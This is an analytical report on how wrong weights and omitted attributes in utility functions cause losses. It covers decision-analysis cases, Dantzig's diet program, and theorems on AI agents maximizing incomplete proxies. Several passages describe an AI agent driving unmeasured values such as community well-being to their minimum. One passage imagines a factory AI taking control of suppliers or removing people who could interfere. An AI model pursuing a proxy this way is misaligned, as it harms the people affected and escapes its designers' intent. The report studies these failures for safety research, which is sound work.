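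Both accounts are right because they make different comparisons. Dawes compared the new bullet with the old one. The new bullet was better on both counts, so it was an improvement under any positive weights. McClelland compared the middle bullet with the best one available, and which bullet is best depends on the weights, which the city had failed to agree on. Equal weights also had an advantage for people who disagree, which neither author mentions. Choosing the middle bullet could lose as much as 0.72 in utility if the true weights were extreme, but choosing either of the other two could lose 1.

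The effect of equal weighting also depends on how someone divides up the attributes. Dawes names stopping effectiveness, serious injury, and harm to bystanders. The last two were almost perfectly correlated, so giving each attribute a third of the weight would in effect put two thirds on avoiding injury. That leaves 0.33 for stopping effectiveness, the weight at which the bullet with the least stopping power ties with the middle one.

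### The Automobile Club's cars

The Automobile Club's ratings of 24 cars are the standard example of a real decision in which equal weights caused a loss (13%) and rank-order weights caused none. Newman's original report, *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (1976), lists every car's scores, so readers can check how firm the result is.

The club gave fuel economy up to 20 of its 88 points and a small turning circle only 3. The attributes conflicted as one would expect, with cars that accelerated well, were quiet inside or protected their passengers in a crash tending to use more fuel. The Volvo 164E won with 68 of the club's points, and the BMW 530i had 59, but with equal weights the BMW scored higher than the Volvo, 87 to 86.

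The 13% loss therefore depends on a one-point difference between two cars. If the BMW had not been among the 24, equal weights would have selected the Volvo, with no loss. The example shows that equal weights can cause a loss of this size in a real list of options, but not how often they do.

Newman also sorted the cars into three price classes. The results there are less one-sided, since each simple method chose correctly in two classes and wrongly in one. Among cars over $6,000, the comparison is again between the BMW and the Volvo, and equal weights choose wrongly. Between $5,000 and $6,000, both equal and rank-order weights select a car tied for first on the club's points. Under $5,000, equal weights select the Datsun 610, the club's top car with 58 points, while rank-order weights select the AMC Matador, with 53, for a loss of about 9%.

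### Getting the order of the weights right

McClelland suggested asking people only to rank the attributes, which is much easier than asking for exact trade-offs. On the quarter circle, if an attribute's true weight is 0.25, any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 keeps at least 95% of the best utility. Large losses came mainly from treating unequal attributes as equal or getting their order wrong.

The simplest way to turn ranks into weights gives the most important of n attributes n points, the next n − 1, and so on down to 1, then divides by the total. For five attributes, these "rank sum" weights are 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07. A steeper version uses the reciprocals 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which gives the top attribute a weight of 0.44. In a third method, the person states the top attribute's weight, and the other weights decline at a rate that fits it.

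With two attributes, rank sum weights are 0.67 and 0.33. If the attributes are ranked correctly, using these weights loses at most 6% on McClelland's frontier when a is 1.1, 11% on the quarter circle and 5% when a is 8, whatever the true weights are. In Denver, they would have kept at least 88%. On a nearly straight frontier, someone who knows only which attribute matters more can maximize that attribute and lose little, because the best option is usually close to that end of the frontier.

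Stillwell and Edwards tested rank-based weights on three decisions for which people had already stated full sets of weights. In Los Angeles, five school board members had weighted 144 measures for judging seven desegregation plans. Scores from rank-based weights correlated at least 0.98 with scores from the members' own weights, while scores from equal weights correlated at most 0.92. For six hypothetical nuclear waste sites, the correlations were 0.99 for rank sum weights and 0.86 for equal weights. For 31 cars rated on the Automobile Club's attributes, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.93 for the rank-based methods and 0.73 for equal weights.

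Ranking does better in these tests, but they mostly measure correlations, which predict loss poorly. In Los Angeles every method, including equal weights, put the same plan first, so the board would have lost nothing by using equal weights. For Stillwell and Edwards's imaginary cars, equally weighted scores correlated 0.90 with the true scores but still led to a loss of 17%. On McClelland's quarter circle, with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the correlation is only 0.35, yet the loss is smaller, at about 10%. The choice of ranking formula also matters. For the waste sites, the reciprocal weights produced an order further from the experts' own than equal weights did.

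Putting the weights in the correct order gives less assurance when there are more attributes, because very different sets of weights can share the same order. In the earlier example, one attribute deserves a weight of 0.7 and the others share 0.3, on a spherical frontier. Rank sum weights that put the important attribute first, and the others in any order after it, keep 99.8% of the best utility with two attributes, about 86% with four and about 61% with ten. They do better than equal weights, but the loss with ten attributes is still substantial.

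Even in a small problem, ranking the attributes correctly may not be enough to identify the best option. The tenant choosing among three flats has true weights of 0.4 for rent and 0.3 each for commute and noise. If she reports only that rent matters most and the other two matter equally, the rank sum method gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Flats A and B then tie at 60 points, although B is six points better by her true weights.

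### What a better search changes

The correlations between attributes depend on which options someone has found. A short or careless search often finds one option that is better than the rest in every way, and any positive weights will select it. As long as the search keeps finding options that improve every attribute, the person gains whatever the weights. Once no such improvements remain, correlation no longer protects against wrong weights, because every further switch makes some attribute worse and whether it is worth making depends on the weights.

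For example, suppose the letting agent who gives commute a weight of 0.4 and noise 0.2, instead of 0.3 each, has found only flat B and the £1,200 flat, which is worse than B on every attribute. His wrong weights do no harm, because he still chooses B, which is worth 62 points to the tenant. If he then finds flat C, he prefers it to B, and the tenant gets a flat worth 61 points to her.

His longer search leaves her worse off, but only by one point. However many flats he found, her loss from his weights could not exceed seven points as long as his choice and the best flat differed by no more than B and C do (40 points on commute and 30 on noise). The loss can be larger if a longer search finds options that are further apart, or if his weights are further from hers.

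## Omitted attributes: why a maximizer drives them down

In *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945), the economist George Stigler calculated how little a person could spend on food and stay healthy. Nutritionists had recommended many low-cost diets, but as far as he knew nobody had worked out the minimum. He had prices for 77 foods and a list of nine requirements, covering calories, protein, minerals and vitamins. By trial and error he found a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

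Stigler's problem is a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits. The mathematician George Dantzig had just devised the simplex method, a general way to solve such problems, and wanted to test it. In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent a total of about 120 working days on Stigler's data and found the true minimum, $39.69, as Dantzig recalled in *The Diet Problem* (1990).

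Neither calculation included taste or variety. With nine requirements, the cheapest diet never needs more than nine foods, however many are available. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), Stigler explained that dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much as his because they allowed for taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. He didn't think anyone should live on his diet, and he noted that a much more varied one would cost only slightly more. But minimizing cost exactly means losing any amount of variety to save a cent.

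In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. He wanted to feel full on less than 1,500 calories a day, so he had the computer maximize the weight of his food, excluding water, using data on more than 500 foods. Each menu looked plausible except for one item.

| Attempt | Odd item in the daily menu | Cause | What Dantzig did |
|---|---|---|---|
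| 1 | 500 gallons of vinegar | The data gave vinegar's water content as zero | Removed vinegar |
| 2 | 200 bouillon cubes | No limit on salt | Allowed at most three cubes |
| 3 | Two pounds of bran | No limit on bran | Added a limit |
| 4 | Two pounds of blackstrap molasses | Molasses had much the same nutrients as bran | Gave up, and ate what his wife Anne chose |

Unlike the vinegar, which came from a wrong measurement, the bouillon cubes came from an omission. They are mostly salt, which has weight but no calories, and nothing in the program made salt count against a menu. Dantzig asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on it. The doctor said there was no need, because "most people had enough sense not to consume too much". Someone writing requirements for people can leave out what common sense will supply, but Dantzig's computer had only the data and formulas he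 gave it.

Dantzig told this story almost forty years later, so the exact amounts may not be reliable, but the pattern is easy to understand. When he limited one food, the next-best food took its place in bulk. Anne Dantzig did use ideas from the menus in a diet she devised, on which her husband lost 22 pounds.

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell warned that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extremes. He compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell was commenting on *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk by Jaron Lanier, who had argued that fears of AI taking over rest on a kind of religious thinking.

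Russell doesn't explain in his short comment why the values should be extreme. If an objective doesn't depend on a variable, a moderate value is as good as an extreme one. Salt reached an extreme in Dantzig's menus because eating more of it added weight without using up calories. An omitted variable is driven to an extreme only if it has some connection of this kind with the variables that count.

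### A budget shared by all attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) connects attributes through a shared budget. In its model, which Neth follows, a state of the world has L attributes, each with a minimum value. People want more of each attribute, but raising any one of them raises the total cost, which has a limit.

An AI agent starts from the present state and changes the world to raise a proxy utility. The proxy increases with each of J attributes and omits the other L − J, of which there is at least one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent eventually gets the proxy utility as high as it can go, or arbitrarily close to that, but assume nothing about how it does so.

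Their Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. For example, a builder with a fixed budget might rate designs for a block of flats by floor area and heating costs, but not soundproofing. If he settled on a design with more soundproofing than the minimum, he could remove a little without changing the design's rating and spend the savings on slightly more floor area. That would raise the rating, so the design he settled on can't have been the best by his own standard. The same argument applies to any omitted attribute above its minimum.

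The proof holds however small the saving and however important the omitted attribute. For example, the builder would remove the last of the soundproofing to gain a square centimetre.

This isn't always a mistake, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, that can add up to at most 5. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. If both floors are zero, the agent chooses x = 0 and y = 5, which is worth 10. No other state is worth more, because each unit adds twice as much utility when it goes to y instead of x. The trade-off frontier is a straight line, so an agent with the correct weights would also choose one end of it.

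### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 concerns how bad the final state can be. Leaving the floors aside for now, a state is acceptable if its true utility reaches a chosen level and its cost is within the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the set of acceptable states to be compact for every choice of level, which here means that the set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. A state that keeps changing in the same direction must therefore eventually exceed the cost limit or fall below the chosen level of utility.

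They prove that this condition is equivalent to the following claim. For any incomplete proxy and any level of true utility, an agent that maximizes the proxy will eventually bring true utility to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The proof in one direction extends the argument about the builder. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. If an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough, the agent can lower that attribute a little further from this state and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than every acceptable state, so neither it nor any state that scores higher can be acceptable. The agent therefore ends up in an unacceptable state as the proxy score approaches its maximum.

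Diminishing returns can produce this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained for each unit of extra cost when the attribute rises slightly:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is true utility, C is cost and sᵢ is the attribute's level. The set of acceptable states is compact if utilities and costs both add up across attributes, each sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, and lowering an attribute always saves at least some minimum amount per unit. The builder's first extra square metre may be worth more than the soundproofing he gives up for it, but eventually another won't be.

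In the example with utility x + 2y, returns don't diminish and the acceptable states are not compact. If the floor for x were −100, a proxy of y alone would lead to x = −100 and y = 105, worth 110, so lowering the floor improves the result. But if the proxy were x alone and the floor for y were −100, the agent would choose x = 105 and y = −100, worth −95. Some incomplete proxies can therefore do enormous harm even when the compactness condition fails, and the condition extends that danger to all of them.

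Theorem 2 also depends on a low floor. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), a supplement that contains the proofs, includes the floor in the theorem, but its discussion mentions only compactness as the key criterion. The published paper lists both conditions.

### A system that recommends content

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that decides which posts or videos to show people. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The squares of their levels can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space.

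True utility is highest, at 20, when every attribute is set at 5. But community well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is fairly hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If the floors are zero, the agent raises those two to √50, or 7.07, and reduces diversity and well-being to zero. True utility is then 14.1, a loss of 5.9. The next table shows the results for proxies with other numbers of attributes.

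| Attributes in the proxy | Level of each | True utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 17.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

These losses follow the cosine rule for wrong weights, because the frontier is part of a sphere and omitting two attributes in this example amounts to a large error in the weights. The proxy with two attributes has weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. They are at an angle of 45 degrees to the true weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71.

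When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated the example, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It ended below its starting value for every pair of attributes they used as the proxy. They had assumed that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. If these both start at 7, while revenue and engagement quality both start at 1, true utility is 16. As the agent shifts resources from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement quality, true utility climbs to 20 when all four are at 5, then drops to 14.1. If all four had started at 2, for a true utility of 8, the same agent would have left people better off.

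The example does not strictly meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that it does and that true utility ends up lower as a result. The model requires that lowering an attribute always reduces the cost, but with squared costs, lowering an attribute below zero increases it. Reducing diversity from 3 to 0 frees 9 units of the budget, while reducing it from 0 to −3 uses 9 units. The agent therefore stops at zero even if the floor is far lower, which limits the loss to 5.9. People end up worse off in the simulation because they started from a good position.

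### Happiness and beauty

Neth's main example has a cost that does keep falling below zero. The two attributes are happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, and a state is affordable if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a true utility of 6.64. The proxy counts only happiness, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. Neth sets the minimum for both at zero, so the agent ends with no beauty and 4.25 of happiness. The other rows of this table show what would happen if beauty could fall below zero.

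| Floor for beauty | Happiness chosen | True utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.36 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 | 7.32 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | 12.32 |

When the floor drops from 0 to −10, the agent gives up ten points of beauty for 0.07 points of happiness. Happiness cannot exceed 4.33 in this example, but the loss grows without limit as the floor falls. The proxy and the budget are the same in every row, so the difference between a moderate loss and a huge one is due only to the floor.

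Neth objects that Theorem 2 therefore shows only that maximizing a proxy would make things worse if the floor were low enough, which it may not be. With both floors at zero, whether things get worse depends on where the world starts.

| Starting state | True utility at the start | True utility at the end | Change | Loss against the best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 | 2.40 |
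| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 | 2.40 |

Starting from (2, 2), people gain slightly even though the agent has eliminated beauty, but they are still 2.40 points short of what they could have had. Neth calls the shortfall from the best state the "ideal proxy loss" and the fall from the present state the "actual proxy loss." The ideal loss is the most that a perfect utility function could add, so someone deciding whether to pay for better measurement should look at that. The actual loss is the relevant one for deciding whether to switch on an agent with the proxy already available.

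Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose utility can't fall below −100. Then every feasible state has a utility of at least −100, including states in which some attribute is arbitrarily low. The set of feasible states at or above that level is therefore unbounded, so it isn't compact. He considers the condition too restrictive, partly because unbounded utilities cause problems in decisions under uncertainty.

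To show that harm doesn't depend on unlimited utility, Neth replaces x + y with

1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which always lies between 0 and 1 but ranks all states in the same order. The best state still has 3.32 of each attribute, and maximizing happiness alone still leads to the corner with no beauty. If the floor for beauty is −10, true utility on the new scale is 0.003, compared with 0.999 for the best state. Theorem 2 can't apply, since it is about losses without limit and no loss on this scale can exceed 1. The agent has nevertheless destroyed nearly everything there was to lose.

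### Neth's balance conditions

Neth keeps Theorem 1 and looks for a better explanation of why it is bad to have every omitted attribute at its floor. He proposes two conditions. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, is that every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. An agent that maximizes the proxy puts every omitted attribute at its floor, so it ends up with less true utility than the best feasible states offer.

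The stronger condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is now above its floor, and that its fall to the floor would leave people worse off than they are now, whatever they gained in exchange. If it holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would.

The happiness and beauty example meets Minimal Balance from any starting point, because the best state has 3.32 of beauty. Whether it meets Actual Balance depends on the starting point. No feasible state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, so the condition holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but not at (2, 2), where it is 4. When the two attributes start out equal, it holds if each is above about 2.12. Minimal Balance fails in the example with utility x + 2y and proxy y, where the best state has none of the omitted attribute and maximizing the proxy loses no utility.

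Neth's conditions also need less precise information about value than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank against the present one. His bounded formula changes neither of these, so both conditions still hold under it, but compactness does not.

Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. The recommender system that starts with diversity and well-being at 7 and the other two attributes at 1 has a true utility of 16. If diversity alone fell to zero, dividing the budget among the other three attributes could raise true utility to 17.3. The same is true of well-being, so Actual Balance fails. Yet the agent still lowers true utility to 14.1, because it drives both diversity and well-being to zero. It would be enough to require that every feasible state with all the omitted attributes at their floors is worse than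 the present one.

Even in this weaker form, the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Theorem 1 establishes what state the agent will bring the world to, and the balance condition adds that people won't like that state. Whether they will like it depends on the particular attributes and can't be proved mathematically.

Neth argues that the condition is plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. One example is a university department that judges its research by the number of papers. It might do well to accept slightly less significant papers in return for more of them, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all. For Minimal Balance, he imagines the attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where a fair settlement wouldn't leave every unrepresented party with nothing.

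This argument is convincing for attributes such as safety or health, which people value highly and would not trade away entirely, but it is weaker for the many minor attributes. For example, a builder who forgets to consider the colour of the letterboxes will get the cheapest colour, and the residents may be glad of the money saved.

### What the theorems leave out

Both theorems describe where the world ends up if optimization continues, but not how long that takes or what happens on the way. Suppose that an agent starts at (3, 3) in Neth's example and first uses the unused part of the budget. It can raise happiness to 3.58 without changing beauty, which raises true utility from 6 to 6.58. After that, it can raise happiness further only by reducing beauty. True utility falls back to 6 at (4, 2) and is 4.25 at the end.

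At (4, 2) the proxy has reached 94% of its maximum. An agent that stopped there would have done no harm overall, but gaining the remaining 6% lowers true utility by 1.75 points. This is one reason both papers discuss stopping an agent or changing its proxy along the way. But the order of events was an assumption, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also permits an agent to reduce beauty drastically at the start for a tiny gain in happiness.

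The theorems cover only proxies for which more is always better. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's statement, discusses the case where the target is an ordinary value. Suppose a factory's AI system has to make 15 widgets, which is what normal efficient production yields. The system seems to have no reason to push anything else to an extreme.

But production varies by chance. If v is the number of widgets made and the score is −(v − 15)², the expected score is

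−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

Once normal production brings the average to 15, the second term is zero, and the system can improve its expected score only by reducing the variance. It might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers or, if it were powerful enough, remove people who could interfere. Here the proxy depends on the variance, though the designer probably never thought of it as a goal. The possible gain is small, since the expected score can never rise above zero, but an exact maximizer would pursue it anyway, just as the builder would remove his last soundproofing to gain a square centimetre.

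Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no chance variation, and only the agent changes the world. Neth shows that the results still hold under uncertainty if each attribute's level stands for its expected value. But true utility then can't depend on whether two attributes tend to go wrong together, which would matter a great deal to a city that could cope with a power cut or a flood but not both at once. Neth also notes that other people's actions or accidents might keep an omitted attribute above its floor, though he thinks it would be unwise to rely on this.

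The most important assumption for everyday cases is that every attribute uses up the budget separately. But some attributes come free with others. If the builder cuts heating costs with thick insulation, he also makes the flats quieter, even though his ratings don't include quietness. Removing the insulation would save money but raise the heating costs, so the argument behind Theorem 1 may give him no reason to remove it.

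This protection lasts only while the two attributes stay correlated. If a cheaper material keeps in as much heat but lets sound through, the builder will switch to it and spend the saving on floor area. Neth makes the same point about proxies that people choose because they correlate with something valuable. The correlation may hold among the states people have seen so far but disappear once an agent looks for easier ways to raise the proxy.

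An agent's options determine whether it can separate the attributes. In the model, if a state is feasible, so is any state that is lower on some attribute and no higher on the others, down to each attribute's minimum. The resources this frees can go towards a small improvement in another attribute. A short list of options lacks these gradations. The letting agent who left out noise picked the flat above a bar. He would have picked a room above a nightclub only if it had been on his list and had beaten that flat on rent and commute.

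## What separates a small loss from a large one

The number of options alone does not explain why the losses differ so much. The Automobile Club compared 24 cars and Denver compared 80 bullets, while an agent that drives an attribute to its floor chooses from infinitely many states of the world. But McClelland's curved frontiers also contain infinitely many options, and a single example with an infinite set of options can produce both a small loss and an enormous one.

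Suppose a town divides its yearly budget among schools, roads and clean water. The shares x₁, x₂ and x₃ add up to 1, and the town's true utility is

U = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + w₃ log x₃

The true weights, which also add up to 1, are 0.5 for schools, 0.3 for roads and 0.2 for water. With a natural logarithm, doubling the spending on an item always adds the same amount of utility, so the first pounds matter most and spending nothing is infinitely bad. The town example and the figures calculated for it are original to this report, not published results.

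### Wrong weights and a missing attribute

An official who uses weights v₁, v₂ and v₃ instead will calculate that extra spending on item i adds utility at a rate of vᵢ/xᵢ. If the rate is higher for water than for roads, he moves money from roads to water, and he stops only when all the rates are equal. Each share is then proportional to its weight. Since the shares and the weights both add up to 1, xᵢ = vᵢ. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) states the same rule for dividing any fixed total to maximize a weighted sum of logarithms.

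Someone with the correct weights would spend wᵢ on each item. The official's loss is therefore

loss = w₁ log(w₁/v₁) + w₂ log(w₂/v₂) + w₃ log(w₃/v₃)

Information theorists call this sum the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how far one set of proportions is from another, and is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Each term depends on the ratio between the true weight and the weight used, so cutting a weight from 0.2 to 0.1 matters more than cutting one from 0.5 to 0.4.

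A loss in units of utility is hard for a taxpayer to interpret but easy to convert into money. Cutting the whole budget by a fraction c lowers utility by −log(1 − c), so a utility loss of L is equivalent to cutting the budget by a fraction 1 − e^(−L).

If the official uses weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the loss is 0.021, equivalent to cutting the budget by about 2%. This is a flat maximum. Halving each error would reduce the loss to a quarter of that, about 0.5% of the budget, consistent with the squared-error rule.

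Now suppose he leaves out water and keeps the other two weights in proportion. He then spends as little on water as he can and divides the rest between schools and roads. The size of the loss depends on the minimum he must spend on water.

| Floor for water, as a share of the budget | Loss in utility | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 1/100 | 0.43 | 35% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.88 | 59% |
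| 1/1,000,000 | 2.26 | 90% |
| 0 | no limit | the whole budget |

In the last row, any budget at all would be better if someone spent it with the correct weights.

Suppose every item must get at least a thousandth of the budget. There are still infinitely many ways to divide the money, and both mistakes involve choosing from the same set. Using moderately wrong weights loses 2% and omitting water loses 59%, so the size of the set can't explain the difference.

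Lowering the floor from a thousandth of the budget to a millionth frees less than 0.1% of the budget for schools and roads, but the town loses three quarters of the value it still had.

Neth's example of happiness and beauty is the same model in different notation. The budget is 20, spending on happiness is 2ˣ, spending on beauty is 2ʸ, and x and y have equal weights in the utility function. If y cannot fall below 0, beauty always gets at least a twentieth of the budget, and omitting it from the utility function reduces true utility as much as a 56% budget cut would. If y can fall to −10, the loss is equivalent to a cut of about 99%.

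Swapping the true and the mistaken weights can change the loss dramatically. Suppose the true weights are 0.625 for schools, 0.375 for roads and 0 for water, and the official uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. He wastes a fifth of the money on water, and that is the whole loss. Omitting something essential can lose everything, whereas including something worthless wastes no more than the resources spent on it.

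### Betting on the wrong probabilities

Kelly arrived at his rule by studying a gambler who bets all his money on every race, divides it among the horses, and reinvests whatever he wins. Kelly showed that the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if he bets in proportion to the horses' chances of winning. If three horses have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, he should bet those percentages of his money on them, whatever the odds. Georgia Tech's *Lecture 5* (2026) adds that even fantastic odds on an outsider are no reason to bet a larger share of his money on it than its chance of winning.

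As Stiffelman (2026) shows in *Investing is Compression*, the gambler's average growth per race consists of three terms:

growth = Σ pᵢ log rᵢ − H(P) − D(P, W)

Here pᵢ is a horse's chance of winning, rᵢ is what the track pays for each pound bet on it, and H(P) measures how uncertain the race is. D(P, W), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the chances and the bets, is the only term the gambler can affect. The town's loss formula therefore gives the growth he loses by misjudging the horses, with chances in place of true weights and bets in place of the weights used. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (Meister, 2024) uses the divergence in the same way to show how misjudging a biased coin slows a portfolio's growth.

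A gambler who bets 40%, 35% and 25% does about 2% worse per race than he could. If he bets nothing on the outsider, he loses all his money the first time it wins, and his chance of surviving ten races is 11%.

However, the 2% loss compounds. After 34 races, a gambler whose bets are slightly wrong typically has about half as much money as one who bet correctly. With a flat maximum, a single mistake loses little, but someone who keeps reinvesting and repeating the mistake can still end up with much less.

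According to Stiffelman, the economist Paul Samuelson objected that the logarithm was an arbitrary choice of utility function. Kelly justified it by reinvestment, because a gambler's winnings multiply from race to race and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. He also described a case where the logarithm doesn't apply. If a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week and he can't reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

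No such argument applies to the town. Using a logarithm for schools, roads and water assumes that plenty of one can't easily make up for a lack of another, and changing that assumption changes the results.

### Whether one attribute can make up for another

The next table keeps the weights, the budget and a floor of a thousandth for each item, but replaces log x with other scores. With −1/x, no amount of spending on schools and roads can make up for a severe lack of water. With √x, having no water at all does only limited harm. With plain x, a pound spent on an item is worth the same however much the town already spends on it. In every row, the official knows the right form of score and has only the weights wrong. Each loss is expressed as the budget cut that would do the same harm.

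| Score for each item | Weights of 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | Water omitted | Value of a pound for water, relative to schools, once water is at its floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/x | 1% | 99% | 127,000 |
| log x | 2% | 59% | 250 |
| √x | 4% | 9% | 11 |
| x^0.8 | 6% | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| x | 0% | 0% | 0.4 |

In the first four rows, as substitution gets easier, the loss from wrong weights grows and the loss from omitting water shrinks. With x^0.8, slightly misjudging all three weights causes a larger loss than leaving water out entirely.

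Wrong weights cause a larger loss under the square root than under the logarithm because the official's split responds more strongly to them. Under the logarithm, a weight of 0.5 for schools means half the budget. Under the square root, the best split gives schools 66%, and the wrong weights cut that to 46%. Leaving out water causes a smaller loss because its correct share falls from 20% under the logarithm to 11% under the square root and less than 1% under x^0.8.

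When the score is plain x, neither mistake does any harm, because schools still have the highest weight and should get all the money above the floors. But if the official's weights put roads slightly ahead of schools, he would spend that money on roads and lose 40%.

The last column of the table gives the ratio of water's sensitivity, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the term, to that of schools when water reaches its floor. A ratio of 250 means moving a pound back from schools to water would do 250 times as much good as harm. If the ratio is below 1, water should stay at its floor.

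McClelland's frontiers fit the same pattern. A plain weighted sum on his frontier with exponent a is equivalent to scoring each share x of a budget as x^(1/a). His quarter circle is the case a = 2, which gives the square root.

### How many attributes are missing

Suppose n attributes matter equally on a spherical frontier. True utility is their sum, their squares can add up to at most 1, and none can fall below zero. Someone who attends to only k of them sets each of those at 1/√k, for a total of √k. Attending to all n would give √n. The share of the best utility kept is therefore

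√(k/n)

which is the cosine rule applied to omitted attributes. Attending to two attributes out of four keeps 71% of the best utility, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender system. Attending to one out of a hundred keeps 10%.

The 71% kept on the sphere and the 59% budget cut aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of utility and the second is a share of the budget. On the sphere, utility rises only with the square root of the budget, so losing 29% of the utility is equivalent to losing half the budget. The table compares both models on the same basis for a hundred equally important attributes, with the floor under the logarithm set at a millionth of the budget.

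| Attributes missing out of 100 | Sphere, utility kept | Sphere, equivalent budget cut | Logarithm, equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 1% | 8% |
| 10 | 95% | 10% | 56% |
| 50 | 71% | 50% | 99% |
| 99 | 10% | 99% | 99.99% |

On the sphere, the equivalent budget cut is the proportion of attributes that are missing, so the loss is small when a few are omitted and very large when nearly all are. Under the logarithm, omitting ten attributes wastes more than half the budget, and omitting even one would waste all of it if the floor were zero.

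That last result is absurd for a minor attribute. A town without flower beds isn't infinitely bad, so the logarithm with a floor of zero suits only things people can't do without. A realistic utility function would probably use something closer to a logarithm for water and something closer to a square root for flower beds. The loss from an omission would then depend much more on which attributes are missing than on how many.

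### A tiny weight on something vital

The examples suggest five conditions that determine how large the loss is, and some of them affect wrong weights and omitted attributes differently.

| Condition | Loss from a wrong weight | Loss from an omitted attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Weight used | Grows as the weight falls further below its true value | The weight is zero, so only the floor limits the fall |
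| Substitution | Larger if attributes easily replace one another | Larger if they don't |
| Floor | Matters only if the weight is very small | Larger if the floor is lower |
| Steepness of the trade-off | Larger if the frontier is nearly straight | Larger if the final cuts gain very little |
| Number missing | Not relevant | Grows with the number and importance of the missing attributes |

Including something vital in a utility function doesn't prevent a large loss if its weight is hundreds of times too small, so whether the weight is zero doesn't cleanly separate small losses from large ones. Suppose the official counts water but gives it a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.2. He then spends a thousandth of the budget on it, and the loss is 59%, the same as if he had omitted water and the floor were a thousandth. With a weight of a millionth, the loss is 90%.

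A better test is how far the most neglected attribute falls below the level it should have. If the official spends at least half of the right amount on every item, the town does at least as well as it would with every item of the ideal budget cut in half. This holds for any number of items and any true utility in which more is never worse. With logarithmic utility, the loss is at most half the budget, or at most a tenth if he spends at least 90% of the right amount on every item. He has no similar guarantee if he leaves an item out, unless that item has a high floor.

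A tiny weight and a weight of zero lead to different losses as the budget grows. Suppose the floor is fixed at a thousandth of today's budget. If the budget grows a thousandfold, an official with a weight of 0.001 spends a thousand times as much on water, and his loss stays at 59%. An official who omits water still spends only the fixed sum, which is now a millionth of the budget, and his loss rises to 90%. The town is better off than before in both cases, but under the official who omits water, it misses out on a growing share of what it could have had.

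The logarithm may also make a vital attribute look safer than it is. Suppose a town's water becomes poisonous if the town spends less than a tenth of its budget on treatment. An official who gives water a weight of 0.09 spends 9%. By the logarithmic formula, he loses only about 5.5%, but the water is now poisonous. His weight is off by little more than a factor of two, and the harm comes from a sudden drop in true utility that the formula leaves out.

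Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this kind of failure in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They find that a proxy can count every attribute and still be catastrophic if it trades them off at the wrong rates and the frontier contains a very bad option. On the town's frontier, one such option is spending nearly everything on schools. Improving the water would mean taking money from something else, so a score that rewards all three items can still rank this option first.

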